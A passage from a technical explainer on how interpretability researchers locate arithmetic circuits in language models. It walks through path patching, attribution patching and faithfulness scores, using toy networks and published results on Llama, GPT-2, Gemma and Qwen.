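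The averaging was also essential. When Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler replacements, including the bare embedding of each token, the model solved none of the problems. The first 15 layers evidently compute information that the later layers depend on, such as whether a token is an operand in a sum of a certain form.

The restricted model was less successful on other prompts. On two-operand prompts it retained 85.4% of the correct answers for addition, 98.7% for subtraction, 88.7% for division and 71.0% for multiplication. The figure for multiplication may be lowest because Nikankin and colleagues needed a larger set of heads for it, many of them outside layers 15 and 16. The model did very well on sums phrased as direct questions, but kept 2% or less of the correct answers on word problems and Python code. A result for "226 - 68 =" therefore may not hold for the same subtraction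 in a word problem.

### How far the accounts agree

Different methods identify overlapping but not identical layers in GPT-J. Stolfo and colleagues found strong attention effects in layers 11 to 18. Mamidanna and colleagues got their best result by allowing transfer in layers 9 to 16. Even then, the restricted model kept only 64.7% of the correct additions, so the two-stage picture fits GPT-J less well than Llama 3.

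The agreement is closer for Llama 3 8B. If Yan's tables count layers from 1, attention stops being needed at exactly the point where Mamidanna and colleagues cut it off. However, if the operands arrive in two successive layers, both transplants should fail at some depth between them, because one operand has moved and the other has not. Yan's summary shows no such depth, but it groups many layers together and the prompts also differ, so this may not be a real conflict.

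Li and colleagues extended the account to mixed expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2), mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. MLPs at the operands mattered only in the first 30 layers, and those at the last position had a positive effect from layer 31 to 37. For some expressions, the intermediate result (here 4) became readable at the last position and then faded as the final result emerged. A model can thus calculate step by step across layers at one position, which is compatible with the absence of subtotals at earlier positions. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so this study supports an account of single-token numbers only indirectly.

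*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is a partial exception to the general account. It decoded the last position's intermediate states into tokens and found operands only after attention layers, never after MLP layers, as the account predicts. But often only one operand appeared, and the paper suggests that the model may need to attend explicitly to only one. The patching results make this unlikely for Llama 3, where separate heads carry the two operands. Decoding could also have missed the second operand, because it finds an operand only if its representation resembles the one the model would use to output that number.

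Newer work starts from this shared account. For instance, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) intervenes only on MLP neurons at the last position in Llama models and defers study of the attention heads that bring in the operands.

### What a total effect leaves open

Suppose that a patch changes a head's output at the last position by d. The final state at that position then changes by

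d + Σ_j Δ_j

where Δ_j is the resulting change in the output of each later component j. Activation patching measures what this whole sum does to the answer, which is the head's total effect. Stolfo and colleagues call the same quantity an indirect effect, because they ask how much of the effect of changing the operands passes through the component.

Components with very different roles can therefore have a high total effect. The head that reads 226 could directly raise the logit of 158, or it could only supply an operand to the later MLP layers. The layer numbers and probes suggest the second, but the patching score would be the same either way. Similarly, an MLP layer at the last position may write the answer or an intermediate feature that later layers use.

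The effects of patching individual components also do not sum to the total effect, because the first MLP layer at "226", the head that carries 226 to "=" and the MLP layers that use it can all receive high scores for the same piece of information. The scores do not show whether these components form a chain, or in which order the information passes through them.

Examining only a component's output does not solve the problem either. When Mamidanna and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix, two heads in Llama 3 8B consistently pointed to the correct answer, head 3 of layer 26 and head 18 of layer 28. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) lists heads with the same layer and head numbers and the same tendency, and removing either one left accuracy at 100%. To find out how much of a component's effect is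 its own, a researcher has to control which later components respond to the patch.

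## Path patching: the procedure step by step

In path patching, the sender is the component whose output the researcher replaces, and the receiver is the component or output that may respond to the replacement. Wang and colleagues used attention heads as senders. Their receivers were either the final state of the residual stream or the query, key or value inputs of other heads.

### The four forward passes

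Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 2 of layer 2, which reads the operator in "226 - 68 =", affects where head 21 of layer 16 attends. The counterfactual prompt is "21 + 17 =". The sender is head 2's output at "=", and the receiver is head 21's query at "=".

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the reference prompt, store the same outputs, and record the logits.
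3. Run the reference prompt again. Give the sender its counterfactual output and hold every other head, at every position, at its stored reference output. Let the MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute. When the run reaches the receiver, save the query it computes from the altered residual stream.
4. Run the reference prompt once more without any of these changes, except that the saved query replaces the receiver's own. Let everything after it recompute, including the other heads, and record the logits.

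The third pass isolates the route from the sender to the receiver by keeping every other head at its reference output, so the sender can't influence the receiver through a third head. The receiver's output stays frozen too, so its new query doesn't affect later heads, and a single pass can save the inputs of many receivers. The fourth pass then shows how much the answer depends on what the receiver got from the sender.

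If the receiver is the final state of the stream, the fourth pass is unnecessary. Only the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after it, so the researcher can read the logits at the end of the third pass. Wang and colleagues call the result the head's direct effect, although it includes the head's effects through later MLP layers.

Freezing all the other heads also keeps a change at "68" from reaching other positions. A search for heads that directly affect the logits therefore needs to cover only the last position, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their study of Llama 2. Path patching can find components at the operands only when the receiver is a key or value at those positions.

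### Working back from the logits

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the model. They patched the path from each head to the logits and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 prompt pairs. The counterfactual prompts kept the sentence but used three unrelated names. A few heads in the last layers, including the three name mover heads, had noticeably larger effects than the rest.

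The next round asks which earlier heads the name movers depend on. A head can receive information in three ways:

| Receiver | Position | What changes if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Where the head writes | Which positions the head attends to |
| Key | Where the head reads | How much attention that position gets |
| Value | Where the head reads | What the head copies from that position |

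Wang and colleagues chose to patch paths into the name movers' queries. The name movers seemed to copy names unchanged, so their values needed no further explanation, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably holds little information about the task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through the queries. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

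They then traced the values of these four heads, which led to four more heads at the second "John". Two of these new heads attend to the token after the first "John", and patching their keys there led to two heads that attend to the previous token. The search took four rounds.

Each round requires choosing which of a head's inputs (queries, keys or values) to patch, and that choice can hide part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues argued that the name movers' keys and values were uninteresting, but didn't test them. They tested all three inputs for the heads in layers 7 and 8. The values mattered most and the queries had no significant effect, but patching the keys revealed three heads that patching the values had not.

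The same search on "226 - 68 =" would start at "=", find the heads that bring in the operands, and continue through those heads' value vectors at "226" and "68". In models whose heads share keys and values, the script must replace the shared keys and values for the receiver head only.

Wang and colleagues never intervened on MLP layers. A search for an arithmetic circuit has to include these layers, because they seem to do most of the calculation. The researcher must also decide whether the MLP layers should recompute or stay frozen when another component is the sender.

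### What stays frozen

A toy network shows how much this decision matters. Head a outputs 2 on the reference prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. An MLP outputs three times head a's output, and a later head outputs twice head a's output. The logit is the sum of all three outputs, so on the reference prompt it is 2 + 6 + 4 = 12.

| Run | Head a | MLP | Later head | Logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
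| Reference, unpatched | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | |
| Activation patching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Path patching, MLP recomputes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Path patching, MLP frozen | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

All three patched runs replace the same output with the same value. The fall of 12 is head a's total effect and the fall of 8 is its direct effect as Wang and colleagues define it. The fall of 2 is only what head a itself adds to the logit. Apart from the final normalisation, multiplying the change in the head's output by the unembedding matrix gives nearly the same answer, so patching is hardly needed to measure it.

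For a head that carries an operand, the last two versions could give very different results. If the head matters only because the MLP layers use the operand, freezing those layers may make the head appear to have almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues describe both versions in the same paper. In Algorithm 1, their pseudocode for the search, they replace one node's output and set every other node to its reference value. They count MLP layers as nodes, so the toy logit would fall by 2. In Appendix B, they freeze only the other heads and let the change pass through the MLP layers, so the logit would fall by 8.

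The appendix is probably closer than the pseudocode to what they did. The pseudocode can't be literally correct, because their nodes include the residual connections, and if those also kept their reference values, the patch could never reach the logits. The heads they report are further evidence for the appendix, since they sit mainly in the middle layers and attend to operands and operators, and such heads should act mostly through MLP layers. However, the appendix covers only heads as senders, so it is unclear whether later MLP layers were recomputed when the sender was an MLP layer.

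Readers of a path patching result should therefore check which components stayed frozen, and not rely on the phrase "direct effect". They should also check whether the researchers recomputed the normalisation steps. Normalisation rescales the whole stream, so if it is recomputed, a patch that shrinks the stream also changes the contribution of every other component. The other details to check are the receiver, the token position, the counterfactual prompt, and whether the researchers patched senders one at a time or in groups.

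The effects of separate routes, like those of single components, don't have to sum to their combined effect. Suppose that a later head copies head a's output and an MLP multiplies the original by the copy, so that the reference logit is 2 × 2 = 4. Setting either head a's direct input to the MLP or the copy to 0 lowers the logit by 4, and so does setting both to 0. The separate effects sum to 8, but the combined effect is only 4. An arithmetic circuit may well behave like this, because its result depends on both operands together.

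### Testing a set of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find connections one at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it into a test of a complete hypothesis, which classifies every path from input to output as important or unimportant. The researcher feeds the reference input to the important paths and the counterfactual input to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

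The difficulty is that paths share nodes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

A(x) = x + f₀(x)

G(x) = A(x) + f₁(A(x))

Suppose the hypothesis is that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output. To test it, the researcher has to change what f₀ sends to f₁ but not what f₀ sends straight to the output. Both go through A. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy every node whose output goes to more than one place, and repeat this until each path has its own copy of the input. The network has four paths, so the function now takes four inputs:

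G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

If all four inputs equal x, this is the original G(x). The path through f₀ to f₁ takes x₃ as its input. The test sets x₃ to the counterfactual input x_c and the other three inputs to the reference input x_r.

For example, let f₀(x) = x², f₁(z) = 3z, x_r = 2 and x_c = 1. The original output is 6 + 18 = 24. In the test, f₁ receives 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 6, so the output is 6 + 9 = 15. This is a change of 9, so the hypothesis is clearly wrong. If the researcher had hypothesized that all of f₁ was unimportant, f₁ would have taken its counterfactual value of 6, and the output would have changed by 12.

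Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average such changes over many pairs of inputs. Let G_H be the output under hypothesis H, and δ a measure of the difference between two outputs. The average unexplained effect is

AUE = E[ δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c)) ]

and the average total effect, which results from calling every path unimportant, is

ATE = E[ δ(G(x_r), G(x_c)) ]

The proportion explained is 1 − AUE / ATE. In the example, G(x_c) = 8, so the total effect is 16. The path hypothesis explains 1 − 9/16, or about 44%, and the hypothesis that f₁ doesn't matter explains 25%. The score can be negative if the patched output is further from the reference output than the counterfactual output is.

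Wang and colleagues' procedure fits this scheme. It feeds the counterfactual input to the paths that run through the sender and reach the receiver without passing through another head. But they take a large change to mean that the path matters, whereas when testing a hypothesis, it means the researcher has left out something important.

A large model has too many paths to list. Each layer that adds its output to the residual stream doubles the number of paths, so the 64 attention and MLP layers of Llama 3 8B give 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Counting attention heads and token positions separately would give even more. A workable hypothesis therefore has to describe paths in groups, such as "all paths through this head's value input".

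Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to study induction, the tendency to continue a repeated phrase the same way as before. For instance, after "Newport Folk", the model predicts "Folk" when "Newport" appears again. They studied a two-layer transformer without MLPs and started from the textbook account of how two heads together produce induction. Separate hypotheses about the second head's value, query and key inputs, each leaving the other inputs intact, explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% respectively, but the combined hypothesis explained only 28.2%. This rose to 73.5% after they added paths from several recent tokens and allowed for one head's tendency to repeat any earlier word.

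A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may also matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority predicts the outcome perfectly and the hypothesis can leave out everyone else. The test also misses paths that cancel each other. If one path raises the logit of 158 and another lowers it by the same amount, the hypothesis that both are unimportant will pass.

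### The cost of a search

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. For each prompt pair, measuring every head's direct effect on the logits takes two passes to store the activations and 1,024 patched passes, so 10,000 pairs take about 10 million passes. The patched passes can take much less compute than full ones because, with every other head frozen, only the MLP layers after the sender have to be recomputed, and only at the last position.

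Testing all pairs of heads takes far more compute. A sender must be in an earlier layer than its receiver, which leaves 496 pairs of layers and 496 × 32 × 32 = 507,904 pairs of heads. Each receiver has a query, a key and a value, so there are about 1.5 million connections, even with only one token position for each. All the receivers of one sender can share the third pass, but the fourth and final pass must be run separately for each connection, or about 1.5 million times for a single prompt pair.

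This is a good reason to work backwards. A receiver in layer 16 has 512 heads in earlier layers, so testing its three inputs takes 1,536 final passes per prompt pair. If the first round yields ten such receivers, the second takes about 15,000 passes, or 1% of the full search. The reduction depends on the first round finding the right receivers.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Attribution patching, the gradient estimate already given for activation patching, can also score paths. For the path from sender h to receiver r, the estimate is

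effect ≈ (a′_h − a_h) · ∂M/∂u_r

where a_h and a′_h are the sender's outputs on the two prompts, M is the measure and u_r is the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything needed to score all the connections on a prompt pair. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used a gradient method of this kind on addition in Gemma 2 2B. The model has more than 79,000 connections, and Sun scored them separately for 64 combinations of operand length.

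In Sun's graph, each MLP layer is a node, and a connection exists only where one node's output feeds directly into another. A route from a head through an MLP to a later head therefore counts as two connections. The score for the direct connection between the heads excludes that route, so it corresponds to path patching with the MLPs frozen. To estimate the version with unfrozen MLPs, a researcher can let the gradient flow back through MLP layers but block it at every attention head.

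In the toy network all these estimates are exact, because every component is linear. The slope of the logit with respect to head a's output is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, and the output changes by −2, which gives the correct fall of 12. Blocking the gradient at the later head reduces the estimate to 8, and blocking it at the MLP as well reduces it to 2. If the MLP output 1.5a² instead of 3a, it would still output 6 on the reference prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, so the true total effect would still be 12. But the MLP's slope at a = 2 would be 6 instead of 3, so the estimate of the total effect would be 18.

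Real models also have such curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with real activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the true effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 20% for completing the sentence about Mary and John and for naming a later year, and 53% for recalling facts.

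Attribution patching also ranks heads inaccurately. Zhang and Wang found rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary and John task. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a search that kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

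One known cause is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes in the query or key hardly alter the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A real patch can be large enough to shift the head's attention to another token. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that an attention weight α becomes large only after its score changes by about ln(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. In the paper's experiments, however, patching a whole state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. Saturation may therefore matter less when the patch changes what a head copies than when it changes which tokens the head attends to.

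Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the later network responds, not to curvature in the patched component itself. To correct it, they add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which changes the estimate in the altered toy network from 18 to the exact value, 12. Applied in five small steps, this correction reduced the error on Llama 3.1 8B from 20% to 4% for the Mary and John task, but only from 53% to 49% for facts. By their count, even the one-step version needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each head. A real patch needs one forward pass and has no approximation error, so it seems better for a shortlist of heads.

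Real patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt most of the errors have the same sign. They patched a small representative sample, took the median error, and shifted all the remaining estimates by that amount. Across three models and three tasks, this left 11% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. Corrections learned on some prompts and applied to others were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects by at least 75% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for one model on the Mary and John task.

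None of these accuracy figures comes from arithmetic, and they may not apply to it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in one model (r = 0.089). For one type of prompt change, the estimate had the wrong sign. A researcher who uses attribution patching on sums should therefore run real patches on both the highest-scoring heads and a random sample of the low-ranked ones, to see what the estimates have missed.

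## Path patching applied to arithmetic: which heads it finds

Zhang and colleagues used path patching to look for the heads responsible for ordinary sums, mainly in Llama 2 7B. A year earlier, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced how GPT-2 small picks a year later than a given one (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023). Two newer searches cover related tasks. Ye, Jia and Ren studied how Gemma 2 9B learns a deliberately wrong kind of addition from examples (*Function Induction and Task Generalization*, 2025). Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5 3B decides which of two numbers is larger (*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, 2026).

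In all four searches the model has to predict only one token. The numbers, prompt pairs and receivers differ.

| Task and model | Numbers and tokens | The two prompts | Receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, Llama 2 7B | Mostly single digits, one token each | 3 + 5 = / 3 < 5 = | Logits |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Years from 1102 to 1798 that split into two tokens, such as 17 · 32 | from the year 1732 to the year 17 / from the year 1701 to the year 17 | Logits, MLP layers 8 to 11, values of heads |
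| Off-by-one addition, Gemma 2 9B | 0 to 9, one token each | 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3= / 1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3= | Logits, values of heads |
| Comparison, Qwen2.5 3B | Four-digit numbers, one token per digit | Is 1987 > 1923? / Is 1923 > 1987? | Logits, heads, single neurons |

### Sums in Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues took each attention head and MLP layer in turn as the sender, with the logits as the receiver, and patched only the last position. Their addition prompts range from bare equations to short stories about apples. They describe the numbers as single tokens, which in Llama 2 means single digits. Some of their examples contain longer numbers, such as 42 + 34, but those prompts already include the first digit of the answer. The models gave the correct next token an average probability of 82%. The counterfactual prompts contain no calculation. For example, a story about Mary's apples ends with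 a question about John's tables.

Fewer than 5% of the 1,024 heads had a notable effect. Patching head 12.22 (head 22 of layer 12) lowered the correct logit by 14%. Zhang and colleagues place the key heads mainly in layers 12 to 17 and write that none comes before layer 12. But five of the ten heads they list as most important (11.8, 18.24, 18.26, 22.25 and 30.31) are outside those layers.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the key heads' attention from the last position over 1,000 reference prompts. Heads 12.22 and 13.11 attend mostly to the two numbers, while heads 11.8 and 14.2 attend mostly to the operator, whether it is a sign or a word such as "plus".

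Path patching with these counterfactuals would not detect a head that only copies 42 to the last position, so heads 12.22 and 13.11 must behave differently when there is something to calculate. They may attend more strongly to the numbers, or the vectors they read may already encode that the numbers belong to a sum. Average attention on the reference prompts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

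Addition and subtraction have almost the same key heads, although the sizes of the effects differ. Multiplication and division have more key heads. Nikankin and colleagues also found a larger circuit for multiplication in Llama 3 8B, but they needed no extra heads for division.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for the heads used to compute powers, written either with a symbol or in words. They found the same five heads for both forms: 11.8 and 14.2, which attend mainly to the operator, and 12.22, 13.11 and 15.15, which attend mainly to the operands. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, six of the top ten heads were the same as on the simpler prompts. The other four attend mainly to ordinary text, such as a full stop or the unit "GB". The results for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B are similar, with a few key heads scattered over the middle layers.

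Patching any MLP layer from 0 to 16 left the correct answer's logit almost unchanged, whereas patching many of the later ones changed it by about 10%. Zhang and colleagues also compared the MLP layers' inputs with the unembedding vectors of the two operands. The similarity stayed near zero until layer 12, rose sharply up to layer 17 and then declined. From layer 17 on, the MLP layers moved the residual stream towards the correct answer and away from other numbers.

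Zhang and colleagues followed one sum, 4 + 3, through the layers. The numbers 3 and 4 ranked highest in layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 in layers 20 and 21, and finally 7 in several layers from 22 to 27. Because 6 and 8 also ranked high in layer 23, they suggest that the model first gets close to the answer and then refines it. This is possible, but the evidence is a measure of similarity on a single sum. The evidence for the effects of the heads is stronger, because it comes from interventions and was also confirmed by knockout.

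### Why early MLP layers seem not to matter

Zhang and colleagues found that the early MLP layers have a near-zero effect, but they patched only the last position. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Nikankin and colleagues, who used activation patching and found that the first MLP layer in Llama 3 8B is important at the operands and the operator.

Path patching to the logits freezes the heads that would carry a change from an operand to the last position. Patching the first MLP layer at "226" would therefore show an effect of exactly zero, even if the model relies heavily on that layer.

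Both studies find that the middle and late MLP layers matter most at the last position. The early MLP layers receive little information about the operands there, because the heads that bring it in act later.

The counterfactuals would also have prevented even activation patching from finding the first MLP layer. When "42 plus 34" becomes "42 nothing 34", every activation at "42" is the same in both runs because of the causal mask. At "34", the embedding is the same, so the first MLP layer's input can differ only through the attention heads in layer 0. Nikankin and colleagues changed the numbers instead, which directly changes what this layer computes.

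To find the early MLP layers with path patching, a researcher would need a counterfactual with different numbers and a receiver at the operands, such as the value input of head 13.11. Zhang and colleagues stopped at the logits, but Hanna and colleagues had already taken this further step in GPT-2 small.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number from 33 to 99 can complete. They had to choose the years carefully because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps 1700 as a single token but splits the less frequent 1732 into "17" and "32". Since 1700 never appears as two tokens in ordinary text, training doesn't teach the model to predict "00" after "17".

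They therefore excluded every single-token year, the opposite of the usual rule. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century, so that each prompt had at least one right answer and one wrong one. This design avoids most of the difficulty of multi-token numbers because the prompt supplies the century of the answer, and the model only has to compare one two-digit token with another.

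The measure has to allow for many correct answers. If YY is the last two digits of the start year and p_y is the probability of the two-digit continuation y, it is

PD = Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

PD is 1 if all the probability goes to later years and −1 if none does. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts.

In the counterfactual prompts, Hanna and colleagues replaced YY with 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which makes wrong answers such as 15 more likely. With the logits as the receiver, MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. Each MLP layer was a separate node in this search, so these direct effects exclude routes through later MLP layers.

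Hanna and colleagues then worked backwards through the four MLP layers. Layers 10 and 11 depended mostly on earlier MLP layers. Layer 9 also depended on head 9.1, and layer 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. For three of the MLP layers, they compared the loss of performance through the direct path with the loss through later MLP layers:

| MLP layer | Direct path to the logits | Through later MLP layers |
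|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

A total effect would combine the two columns and hide the fact that layer 8 mainly prepares information for the layers after it.

The heads in the circuit attend from the last position to the start year. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the outputs most favoured the token YY. The outputs of MLP layers 9 and 10 instead favoured the years after YY, and the output of layer 11 favoured roughly the next fifty years. So the heads seem to copy the start year, and the MLP layers seem to do the comparison. No single neuron in layer 10 can do the comparison, but the ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons can together do a rough version of it.

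In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues made the heads' values at the start year the receivers. MLP layers 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 then had large effects, although the early layers had shown almost no effect when the logits were the receiver. The choice of receiver can therefore change whether early MLP layers look important, even with the same method and model. This supports the explanation of the difference between the Llama studies.

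The heads' queries and keys also matter somewhat. Replacing them with counterfactual ones reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, partly because the heads attend only weakly to the start year when it ends in 01. Hanna and colleagues traced the keys to much the same components as the values, but did not trace the queries.

The model kept about 89% of its original PD when everything outside the main circuit received counterfactual input, but PD fell to −0.366 when only the circuit received it. GPT-2 small also uses the same components where it shouldn't. If the sentence says that a war *ended* in 1732 and *started* in "17", the model still favours later years. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* later used the greater-than task to test whether cross-layer transcoders, which describe a model's computation in terms of learned features, can recover a known mechanism.

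### Off-by-one addition in Gemma 2

Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B examples in which every sum is one too large, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by "3+3=". If the model picks up the pattern, it answers 7. The counterfactual prompt has correct examples and the same final question, so the answer is 6. A component that only adds 3 and 3 does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has little effect. The search can therefore find the components that turn 6 into 7, but not those that compute 3+3.

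The search used 100 prompts with four examples each. Gemma 2 gave the shifted answer on only 33% of these prompts, so many of the effects are changes in the logits rather than the loss of a shifted answer. Later tests used 16 examples, and accuracy reached 86%.

Ten of the model's 672 heads changed the normalised logit difference by more than 2% when the logits were the receiver. The strongest one that Ye and colleagues discuss, head 39.7, changed it by 27%. They divided the ten heads into two groups by attention pattern, then used the values of six of the ten as receivers and found eight more heads.

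| Heads | Layers | Where they attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 previous token heads | 29 to 38 | From the answer in an example to the "=" before it | Record that the answer is not the expected one |
| 6 function induction heads | 25 to 39 | From the last "=" to the answers in the examples | Bring "add one" to the last position |
| 4 consolidation heads | 40 and 41 | To their own position and the start marker | Combine the information into an output |

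The arrangement resembles induction, where one head records which token came before and another uses that to continue a repeated phrase. Here the model seems to carry over an operation instead of a token. The account is incomplete, because function induction head 25.13 comes before all eight previous token heads and must get its information from somewhere else.

To see what each function induction head contributes, Ye and colleagues added its output to a prompt that only asks the model to repeat a number x. Head 39.7 made x + 1 more likely, and head 32.1 did the same for all digits above x. They also tested three weaker heads that fell below the 2% threshold. One of these made x less likely, and another made x − 1 less likely. All nine heads together produced the full "add one" effect, so a search that keeps only heads above a threshold can miss useful parts of a mechanism. Replacing the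 outputs of the original six was still enough to return the model to ordinary addition.

Ye and colleagues repeated the search on Llama 3 8B, with single-token numbers from 0 to 999, and on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, with digits. They found the same three groups, although the consolidation heads in Mistral were less clear. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. None of the heads they report for this model is among the ten that Zhang and colleagues rank highest for sums. Both searches patched heads to the logits of the same model, but Zhang and colleagues used counterfactuals that remove the calculation, while Ye and colleagues changed only the worked examples. A list of "arithmetic heads" is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt pairs used to find them.

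### Number comparison in Qwen2.5

Bhardia and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 3B questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:" and swapped the two numbers to change the correct answer from "Yes" to "No". They began with activation patching, copying activations from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt. At the last position, head 24.5 restored 0.37 of the logit gap and head 24.7 restored 0.20, while no other head exceeded 0.08. The same two heads ranked highest for numbers of two and eight digits.

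They then used path patching to find which heads feed into heads 24.5 and 24.7. The strongest sender was head 20.12, with an effect of 0.15 through head 24.5 and 0.10 through head 24.7. Head 19.0 had an effect of 0.08 through head 20.12.

Finally, Bhardia and colleagues used individual neurons as the receivers, choosing those whose outputs most strongly favour "Yes" or "No" when projected onto the vocabulary. Head 24.5 contributed most to the main "Yes" neuron, in layer 30, and head 24.7 to the main "No" neuron, in layer 31. They conclude that the circuit divides after head 20.12 into one branch for each answer.

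The prompts don't show whether these heads compare the numbers or already represent the answer, because every pair uses ">" and moves from "No" to "Yes". Adding questions with "<" would help to distinguish the two. The circuit may also depend mostly on one digit of each number. On the input side, patching had its main effect at the first digits, and if the four-digit numbers are uniformly random, the first digits differ in eight pairs out of nine. A search restricted to pairs such as 1987 and 1923, which share their first two digits, would show whether the same heads handle the later digits.

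Bhardia and colleagues report the same structure in all four Qwen models they tested. The evidence is good for Qwen3 1.7B, where head 15.9 has effects of 0.25 and 0.15 through two heads in layer 17. It is much weaker for the larger models. The strongest connection the paper lists has an effect of 0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.02 in Qwen3 4B.

The researchers didn't run path patching on Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 9B because they judged that no small set of heads stood out enough to serve as receivers. This is reasonable for Gemma 2, whose best head scored only 0.08 in activation patching. In Llama 3, however, head 15.4 scored 0.23, slightly more than the best head in Qwen2.5 7B. A stronger reason to treat Llama 3 differently from the Qwen models is that its "Yes" and "No" prompts already form separate clusters in the residual stream at layer 13, two layers before head 15.4. In the Qwen models, they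 separate only after the layer that contains the main heads. Head 15.4 may therefore pass on a comparison made by earlier components, and path patching with this head as the receiver would be a direct way to look for those components.

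## Testing whether the circuit found is the right one

Path patching produces a ranked list of heads and MLP layers, which can omit components the model relies on, include some it doesn't need, or apply only to the prompts used in the search. Researchers test a proposed circuit with knockouts, usually by mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. This removes information specific to the current prompt but keeps what the prompts have in common.

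### Faithfulness

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is knocked out. Nikankin and colleagues averaged each component's output at each position over all their arithmetic prompts. They then ran another 100 prompts per operator with every component outside the circuit fixed at its average. Their measure of performance, NL, is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The faithfulness of a circuit c is

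F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL(M) is the value for the full model, which is always 1 because the test uses only prompts the model answers correctly. NL(∅) is the value when every component is fixed at its average. The model then gives the same output for every sum, so NL(∅) is a baseline for a model that has no information about the operands.

Here are some invented values for "226 - 68 =":

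| Run | Logit of 158 | Highest logit | NL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 22 | 22 | 1 |
| Circuit only | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Everything knocked out | 12 | 16 | 0.75 |

The faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.8. But the circuit gets the sum wrong, because some other token has a higher logit than 158. If the circuit raised the logit of 158 to 19.8, the faithfulness would be 0.96 and the answer would still be wrong.

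For Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators. They conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but this doesn't mean that the circuit solves 96% of arithmetic problems correctly.

The score is good evidence about the attention heads, since the circuits keep only about 6 to 20 of the model's 1,024. It is much weaker evidence about the MLP layers, which do the adding. The circuits keep most of these layers, so the model would be expected to still add. It would be useful to compare the score with that of the same MLP layers and an equal number of random heads. To learn how the MLP layers calculate, a researcher has to knock out individual neurons.

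### How the score depends on the knockout

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much a faithfulness score depends on the details of the experiment. Their main example was the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 87% for it, meaning that the circuit's average logit difference was 87% of the full model's.

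| Change to the experiment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Knock out connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Knock out at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

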